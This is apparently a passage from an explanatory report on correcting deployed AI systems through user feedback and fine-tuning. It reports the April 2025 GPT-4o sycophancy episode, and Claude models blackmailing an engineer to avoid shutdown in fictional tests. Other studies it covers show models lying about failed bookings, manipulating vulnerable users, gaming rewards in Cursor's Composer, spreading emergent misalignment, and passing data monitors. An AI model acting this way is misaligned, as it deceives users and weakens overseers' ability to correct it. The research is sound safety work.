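Some responses are abrupt. A school may give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can greatly change the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues give a simplified version in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A learner that retrains on the latest data alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

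Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by letting the learner keep all the models it has deployed and pick one at random for each prediction. If the learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, this mixture becomes stable, meaning no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces. The result holds however the data respond to the models, though proving that regret grows this slowly still requires the usual assumptions. In the toy case, a learner that trains on all past outcomes ends up hovering around one half. Finding a single stable model above the threshold can be PPAD-hard, which means no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

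### A stable point need not be a good one

When the bank's prediction settles at 2%, it matches the actual default rate, so retraining changes nothing. But only 1% of borrowers would have defaulted without the interest surcharge, and no amount of accurate feedback on the prediction will reveal that the surcharge causes half the defaults.

The runaway case can also count as stable. Suppose a rule forbids the bank from predicting more than 10%. With ε = 1.2, the prediction climbs to 10% and stays there while 13% of borrowers default. No permitted prediction fits these data better, so the model meets the definition of stability.

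Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from *performative optimality*, which means having the lowest loss when the model's own effect on the data is included. In one of their examples, a model predicts a coin flip from a feature that is either +1 or −1. The chance of heads is 1/2 + μ + εθ when the feature is +1 and 1/2 − μ − εθ when it is −1, and the model predicts 1/2 + θ and 1/2 − θ. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

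With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% for the first group, which matches the true rate. The optimal model predicts 83%, while the true rate is 77%. This overestimate makes the flips easier to predict, so the optimal model has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188). If the data respond weakly to predictions and the loss is well behaved, the two models are close together. But both are defined by prediction error, which a system can reduce by making people more predictable. Prediction error doesn't measure whether this is good for them, so someone outside the feedback loop has to judge that.

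### When users' tastes move too

In the bank's case, the model changes the facts but not the standard of accuracy. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the standard changes too. Users see several outputs and tend to pick the one closest to their preferences. The next version trains on those picks, while the users' preferences drift towards what the system shows them. The paper cites an experiment in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant shifted their own opinions on the topic.

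If the system trains only on users' picks, it can collapse onto a single kind of output, and users' preferences can shift to match. Any kind of output can be the end point, and one with a large enough head start wins. Wei and colleagues call this result "winner lock-in". Small advantages compound quickly. Suppose users choose from many candidates at a time, rewards run from −1 to 1, and an output with a reward one unit higher is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be picked. An output with a reward 0.1 higher than its rival's then goes from even odds to 148 to 1 in 50 rounds, even if users' tastes stay the same.

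Mixing enough fixed reference data into each round removes the lock-in and leaves one end point, whatever the starting position. This works like leakage in adaptive control, a pull towards a default. With the same sharpness of choice, however, the bound on how much one round can magnify a difference is about 139, so the proof holds only if reference data make up more than 99% of the training mix. The true threshold may be far lower, since the bound covers the worst case. Somebody also has to choose the reference data, and if they contain past mistakes, the system will keep some of them.

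### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind in a real product happened at OpenAI, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a detailed history of it. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. For each update, it ran further reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers.

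The April update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

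Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares a small random group of users given the new version with everyone else, users seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

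The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which reduced the problem without altering any parameters. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

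OpenAI said in its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it added that sycophancy tests would become part of the release process, that behaviour problems could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and that some updates would go to volunteers first. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, so they are not evidence of how the process worked afterwards.

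OpenAI added the thumbs data to improve the model, but the A/B test that should have caught a mistake also relied largely on users' immediate approval. A check that shares the training signal's bias will tend to confirm whatever the model learned from that signal. The people who noticed the problem were judging the model by a different standard, but they had no numbers to set against the test results. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed remains uncertain.

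The episode went much better as a test of whether a company can catch and reverse a fault. Full deployment lasted only a few days, and feedback from the whole user base helped reveal what the small test had missed. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Even one message per user per week comes to about 70 million a day, so the model gave well over 100 million answers before the first fix. The rollback also couldn't undo anything that users had done on the model's advice.

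OpenAI could undo the sycophancy because it had a better version to go back to. It restored parameters it had already judged acceptable rather than training the sycophancy away with another round of feedback. This supports using correction to maintain a reasonably good model, but it is little evidence that correction could have produced one. The change was also easier to notice because it was sudden. If the same shift had been spread over fifty small updates, no single release would have stood out, and the previous version would have been almost as sycophantic as the current one.

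### Training on users' approval

Researchers had already produced much worse behaviour in the same way in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave positive or negative ratings. The team repeatedly collected conversations with the latest model and trained it on the ratings, until the ratings stopped improving.

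Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted approval for things like drug use, and the model learned to give it.

The team then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. So someone who checked the average rating, or read a hundred randomly chosen conversations, could easily miss the problem. The corrections had the wrong sign for the gameable users, much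 as they did at some frequencies in Rohrs's controllers.

Mixing in standard safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It improved scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying but nudged users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

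Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, and no real people took part. Their results therefore show that user feedback can teach targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. A later simulation suggests that the problem extends beyond therapy and bookings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences, and deception increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

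Evidence from real users shows a milder version of the same pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on users' "Love" reactions to its answers. Users leave these reactions on only about one answer in a thousand, so the team trained a reward model to predict them. They added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions on at least a million live prompts each.

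| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. So the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every reply. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Per 100,000 answers, the most heavily trained version gained about 28 hearts and gave about 2,080 more answers containing "bye". The 9.7% gain in hearts is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Han and colleagues thought the middle version struck a healthy balance, and saw no repeated goodbyes in it. Finding that balance required a measure of helpfulness separate from the hearts.

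### New judgments for each new model

Companies often correct a system using a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human judgments. Training may then lead the system to give answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called *overoptimization*. The usual remedy is to collect human judgments of the new answers, retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the remedy over four rounds on a language model with 410 million parameters. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a model with 7 billion replaced the human judges. In each round, this judge compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. Most results come from eight repetitions.

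The remedy partly worked. The reward model's scores moved closer to the judge's with each round, and keeping all earlier comparisons worked better than using only the newest ones. After the first round, a system that had moved far enough from its starting point earned negative scores from the judge, while equivalent systems after four rounds still earned positive ones. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

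The starting point of each round mattered as much as the new data. The most robust method restarted from the original model each time, with a better reward model. When training continued from the latest system instead, that system overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its answers had become less varied, which gave it less to learn from, much like the uninformative signals that cause bursting. Starting each round partway between the old and new parameters produced steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

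This is a problem for online correction, which normally continues from the deployed parameters. In this experiment, better feedback arrived on time but did not reliably repair a system that had learned to exploit the old reward. The networks were very small, so larger ones may recover more easily. But the judge's standards never changed, which made correction easier than it would be in deployment among people the system influences.

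*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle with live users. Meta trained 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and released eight of them between August 2024 and April 2025. Seven of the eight increased both the number of people who used the characters and how much they used them.

The exception, version 12, shows overoptimization in production. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred its answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but another trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time. This disagreement was a useful warning, as the depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. The team then set a ceiling of 65% on these win rates, reasoning that a larger apparent gain probably meant that the model was exploiting the reward.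 Engagement rose again in the next three versions.

Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 60.8% of that batch's interactive chats but in only 50.3% of October's, which is about chance. A new version trained on the October batch reached 64.4%. New features and changing users may explain part of the drop, so it doesn't measure the model's own influence. Still, a reward model can lose its value within weeks unless people keep supplying judgments.

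All of this worked towards the team's stated goal of engagement. The cycle corrected version 12 because engagement fell. This signal would not have led it to correct a version that kept people chatting in ways that were bad for them.

### Products that retrain within hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates some of its models much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. They explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

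0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) shows that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

This is close to the low-stakes setting in Christiano's argument. A bad suggestion usually distracts the user only briefly, and feedback arrives almost at once. But at this volume the system handles about 33 million requests during a two-hour update delay, so it is safe mainly because each error is small.

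Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does more with each decision because it edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In an A/B test, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

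Composer also learned to game the reward, in at least two ways. The company at first discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits dropped sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

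Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk with live training but also less likely to go unnoticed, because real users want their work done. Each attempt becomes in effect a bug report. Their two examples support this, and a simulated environment might have missed both. But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as they say themselves. The drop in edits showed up on a chart that engineers were already watching. Code that looks right and survives in the project would improve the same metrics even if it contained a security hole, and users might not report the hole until a year later.

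The company expects this feedback to become slower. Users now typically react within an hour of an edit, but as agents take on longer tasks, people may check on them only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think such feedback will be clearer, since users will be judging a finished result. But each judgement will also cover many more decisions, and a user who approves the result may never look at how the agent reached it.

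## What fine-tuning changes besides its target

Even if feedback is accurate and arrives quickly, an update may change more than the fault it is meant to correct. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. It adjusts parameters that the model also uses in situations the examples don't cover.

Take a program that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Suppose its prediction for one list of features, x, is too low by e. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes its prediction for another input, x′, by

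η × e × (x · x′),

where x · x′ is the sum of the products of matching features. If every feature is 0 or 1, both inputs have ten features and they share five, the prediction for x′ moves half as far as the prediction for x. For small steps, neural networks follow roughly the same rule, with the output's sensitivity to each parameter in place of the features.

Without some overlap, a correction would fix the model's response only to the exact message that prompted it. But the formula doesn't distinguish related faults that the update should fix from good behaviour that it should preserve. Developers can't calculate the overlap for every prompt a language model might receive, so an update's side effects are a little like the unmodeled dynamics of a plant in control theory.

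### Losing old skills

Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new ones, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and reinforces the right ones. The team taught a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare ones that had learned the new task equally well.

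Scores on tests of older skills hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the older tests.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. The classifier had to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose that, shown a 4, it answers "4" 50% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and an odd digit 40% of the time. Reinforcing its own right answers removes the odd digits and leaves "4" and "2" in about the same proportion as before. Training it only on the label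 "2" would make it equally accurate but move its answers much further from the originals, with a divergence of 2.3 instead of 0.5.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning with the set of correct labels that changed the classifier's behaviour least. The classifier then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to reduce forgetting by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.

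This is encouraging for companies that correct a deployed model by scoring its own answers. They can measure the divergence on new data without retesting every old skill. But reinforcement barely corrects the model on prompts it nearly always gets wrong. Fixing those errors probably requires outside examples, and training on them caused the most forgetting. Each experiment also taught only one new task, so the results don't show how small losses add up over hundreds of updates.

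Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found this effect even with common, harmless datasets, though it was smaller than with harmful data. The paper warned that even a model with impeccable safety training might not stay safe after a customer fine-tuned it for an ordinary purpose.

A network may also gradually lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks. With standard methods, the networks learned later tasks less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. One possible cause is that some units get stuck at zero. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens on every example, the gradient for the unit's weights is zero,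 so gradient descent doesn't change them and the unit keeps outputting zero.

Dohare and colleagues preserved their networks' ability to learn by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units. They trained these networks from scratch, so the results don't show how soon a large language model would lose this ability during fine-tuning. Still, a developer can't assume that later corrections will work as well as early ones.

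### Narrow training, broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause bad behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave harmful or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning was about 50%.

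Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They therefore suspect that both the code and the intent implied by the answers matter.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, some with a recognizable meaning. One feature was more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such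 answers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the loss on the new examples. But the character has other habits, so the model's behaviour also changes on unrelated questions. Later work at OpenAI, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features had weakened, and that reactivating some of them could make misaligned models behave well again.

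Training could in principle teach only the narrow habit. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, achieved this, but they needed to add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. The broad change had a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations, which helps explain why training tends to produce it even though the examples show only the narrow habit.

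User feedback would usually mix good and bad examples. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct answers with incorrect ones, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, while insecure code had to make up 75% of the mix. The feature for dubious characters became noticeably more active at only 5% incorrect data, before their standard test detected any misalignment. Inspecting a model's internal activity might therefore warn developers earlier than questioning it would.

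Emergent misalignment also appeared after reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. So a bad scoring rule can have broad effects even if nobody writes bad examples. For instance, if raters reward the shop's email assistant for misleading promises about refunds, it may become less honest about other things too.

Screening the training data doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that data could pass a monitor similar to Anthropic's production monitors and still misalign a small research model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of training a model on the same false claims. For 11 of 12 claims, training on answers from a model told to assert the claim caused more misalignment than training on texts describing a world where the claim was true. The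 study's screening methods did not identify the more harmful dataset.

It is less clear how often harmless updates have such effects. Wang and colleagues saw mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent answers after only 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmless human-written data. But *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual test overstates the problem. The test found emergent misalignment in a small model fine-tuned on several ordinary datasets, but a manual check showed that it had counted several kinds of answers that didn't fit the definition.

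### Reversing the damage

Good examples can also have broad effects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time. Training this model on 140 examples of secure code, in 35 steps of four, reduced the rate to 0.1%. Training it instead for the same number of steps on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

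The repair was incomplete on a wider set of tests, where some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

More recent work by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covers a wider range of faults. AI agents devised training methods and data to correct ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods substantially reduced the failures, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to tests the agents had not trained on. Anthropic notes that the researchers did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In a continually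 updated model, the gains would have to last through such training repeatedly.

### Repairs that work only in some contexts

A repaired model may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, either in one dataset or one after the other. They then asked general questions in two ways. One was the usual wording. The other added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which resembles a programming task. For GPT-4o, the rates of misaligned answers were:

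| Fine-tuning data | Usual wording | Python format |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

Training on the good conversations in the mixtures made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the misalignment remained when the prompt looked like programming. An evaluation with only the usual wording would have missed almost all of what remained.

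The results were much better when the good data came after the bad data instead of being mixed with it, and this order is closer to how a developer would correct a known fault. The remaining misalignment appeared on only two of the eight questions. But a deployed system may receive good and bad feedback in the same week, and an update that combines them is more like training on a mixture.

The context that triggers misalignment can be ordinary. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered their usual questions well. But when they changed a prompt about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

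Another repair, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that asks for the bad behaviour. The aim is for the model to link the behaviour to the instruction, so that it behaves well when the instruction is absent. This often worked, but the instruction itself could become a trigger, and sometimes so could harmless prompts with similar wording. Training a model on its own outputs helped here too. In one test, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time with the original instruction after training on its own outputs, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's.

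### When good data make a hidden fault worse

Adding good data can even strengthen a hidden behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, first showed this with a harmless habit. They instructed a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for users called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from such data if it has the same starting parameters. A copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on both sets, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

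Training for more steps on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect. Clarke and colleagues explain it with a simple statistical model. In the original lists, the habit could be linked either to the task of continuing a list of numbers or to the name Michael. Training favours the task, because it is the more prominent feature, and ordinary conversations don't involve that task. The added lists show the same task without the habit, so training now links the habit to the name. In their model, the share of the habit that appears when the name does is

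L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)),

where n is the number of lists with the habit and m the number without it. The number q runs from 0 for unrelated added data to 1 for data that match the original task. The constants a and c describe how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, for the task and the name respectively.

With n = 5,000 and the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% without added data. Adding 5,000 matching lists raises it to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. Adding unrelated data leaves it at 3%. Clarke and colleagues treat this model as a simplified hypothesis, and it leaves out some of their results, such as the effect of the optimizer.

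They then tested a harmful behaviour, using examples that showed the model gaming the criteria for simple tasks, with an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When the team replaced 80% of the examples with the model's ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7% with the instruction but was only 4.5% with a normal one.

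The models were small and the data was deliberately constructed, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a commercial system. But the results show that checking each batch of training data separately is not enough, because an update may combine harmless examples from this week with earlier examples that had little effect on their own.

### Why a correction may stay local

The same ambiguity can affect a correction. Suppose the shop's assistant makes misleading promises in both email and chat. One weight represents its general tendency to do so, and another represents an adjustment that applies only to email. The general weight starts at 1 and the email weight at 0. Staff notice the problem only in emails, so every correction is based on an email.

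Gradient descent lowers both weights equally until their sum is zero. The general weight is then 0.5 and the email weight is −0.5. The misleading emails stop, and so do the corrections, but half of the original tendency remains in the chat window. The remaining share would be 90% if the signal that identifies an email were three times as strong as the general signal, and 10% if it were a third as strong.

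Ratings from the chat window could make this worse if customers there like the misleading promises and the shop includes their ratings in the same updates. Training would then keep the tendency in chat at 1 and remove it from emails by setting the email weight to −1. The assistant would learn to be honest only by email, even though the shop had corrected every fault it knew about.

These numbers are only illustrative, since a language model has no single weight for honesty. But feedback from one setting doesn't determine whether the model learns to be honest in general or only in that setting, because both would produce the same corrected emails. Which it learns depends on its existing parameters, the rest of the data and the training method.

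### What helps a correction generalize

Anthropic faced this problem after it released Claude 4. In fictional test scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. The tests instead gave the model tools and let it act on its own.

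The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the tests, and in every example the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Expanding this dataset to about 85 million tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) reduced the rate to about 1%.

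A dataset of only 3 million tokens worked equally well, although it looked much less like the tests. It contained conversations in which users asked the assistant for advice about ethical dilemmas they faced. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour. The quality of the explanations mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

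Training on near-copies of a failed test can also make the test less useful for detecting the underlying fault. Kutasov and colleagues found that this could reduce misbehaviour on the test without reducing it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

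More varied settings also helped. The model's behaviour in the tests improved faster when the team added tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises, although the model never needed the tools, and made the system prompts more varied. A developer correcting an error could similarly place it in many settings and explain why the right answer is right, instead of repeating the case that a user reported.

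OpenAI had less success with a related approach. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, it trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well. A second model trained on documents about AIs that behaved badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The first model did best on questions similar to the documents, but in conversations there was little consistent difference between the first two. When the models had to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

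The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic used documents about its own principles and stories about AIs that acted on them, and its later reinforcement learning targeted harmless behaviour. OpenAI used a different set of documents and left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Still, the OpenAI result shows that a lesson may not carry over to new settings even when the training text gives good reasons for it.

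Earlier training also affects what a model learns from a correction. Anthropic trained two models on different descriptions of the values they should have, then fine-tuned both on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model generalized the examples according to its own description, even on unfamiliar subjects such as art and transport. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. The same correction may therefore affect two models differently, even if they behaved identically in every case checked.

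### Online correction needs generalization too

Each online correction is a form of training, so it has to generalize from the errors people noticed to the ones they didn't, even though online correction is supposed to reduce the need for a goal to generalize from training to deployment. Suppose one wrong goal causes errors in 1,000 kinds of situation. If every update fixes only the kind that prompted it, the total harm is 1,000 × d × c, where d is again the update delay and c is the harm from each wrong decision. If the first update corrects the goal itself, the harm can be as low as d × c.

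Side effects add another requirement. Suppose each correction creates b new faults on average, and each of these later needs its own correction. One original fault then requires

1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b)

corrections. That is two if b = 0.5 and ten if b = 0.9. If b is 1 or more, the expected number has no limit. None of the fine-tuning experiments described here measured b over a long series of updates, so they can't show whether such a process would settle.

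Getting a correction to generalize may still be easier than getting the original goal right. The developer has a real example of the fault, can test variations of it, and can restore the previous version if the update causes harm, as OpenAI did after its GPT-4o update. The quick reversal of emergent misalignment is also encouraging, but the model in that experiment had behaved well before the bad fine-tuning, so a few good examples may have been enough to restore what it had already learned.

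The CoinRun agent had never learned to pursue the coin, so it had no earlier goal to return to, and Armstrong and colleagues only partly corrected it. The two systems are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that correction works better at restoring a goal than at teaching a new one. If so, developers who rely on small updates during deployment still depend on how well the original training generalized.

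## Testing a model that keeps learning

Every correction also produces a model that nobody has tested. A company that releases two versions a year can repeat its safety tests on each one. Doing so is much harder if a new version appears every few hours, or if each user's copy learns separately.

### What a test before release describes

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights (the parameters that training adjusts), test it and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Users get the same model the testers examined, so the results hold until the next version. In talks in 2025 and 2026, Chan pointed out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single base model that doesn't change.

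Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, state this assumption formally. Let z stand for everything a system carries over from its experience, including its weights, its stored memories and the conversation so far. Its answer to an input x then follows the probabilities

p(answer | z, x).

In a frozen model without memory, z never changes, so testers only have to try enough inputs. If z changes after release, their results apply only to the model as it was when they tested it.

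A conversation changes z until the session ends, stored memories change it for longer, and weight updates change the model itself. Chatbots already widely use conversation context and stored memories, so test results from a newly released model may not apply to a chatbot with months of memories.

The Oxford article illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which learns from the suggestions users accept or reject. Over six months, it learns how to exploit software flaws from conversations with security researchers. It also learns to refuse less often, because users who object to its refusals usually have a legitimate reason. It may also learn to recognize questions that sound like tests and answer them more cautiously. Its original test results no longer describe its behaviour, even though no one has attacked it or set out to change it in these ways.

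As of late November 2026, no leading developer appears to continually update the weights of a general-purpose model while it is in use. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI lab had released a model updated this way. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues still described weight updates after deployment as a subject of research. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey from August, describes developers revising deployed models in successive versions. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, which is indirect evidence that the company still works in separate releases. Companies reveal little about how often they update their models, so outsiders can't be certain.

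The closest exception is Cursor's coding agent, Composer, whose five-hour update cycle Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026.

Companies have reasons both to build models that keep learning and to hesitate. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that no finite training phase can capture the complexity of the world, and that occasional retraining only postpones the problem. But Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that if a model learned from every conversation, even well-meaning users could eventually make it forget its initial training.

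### Limited changes and readable changes

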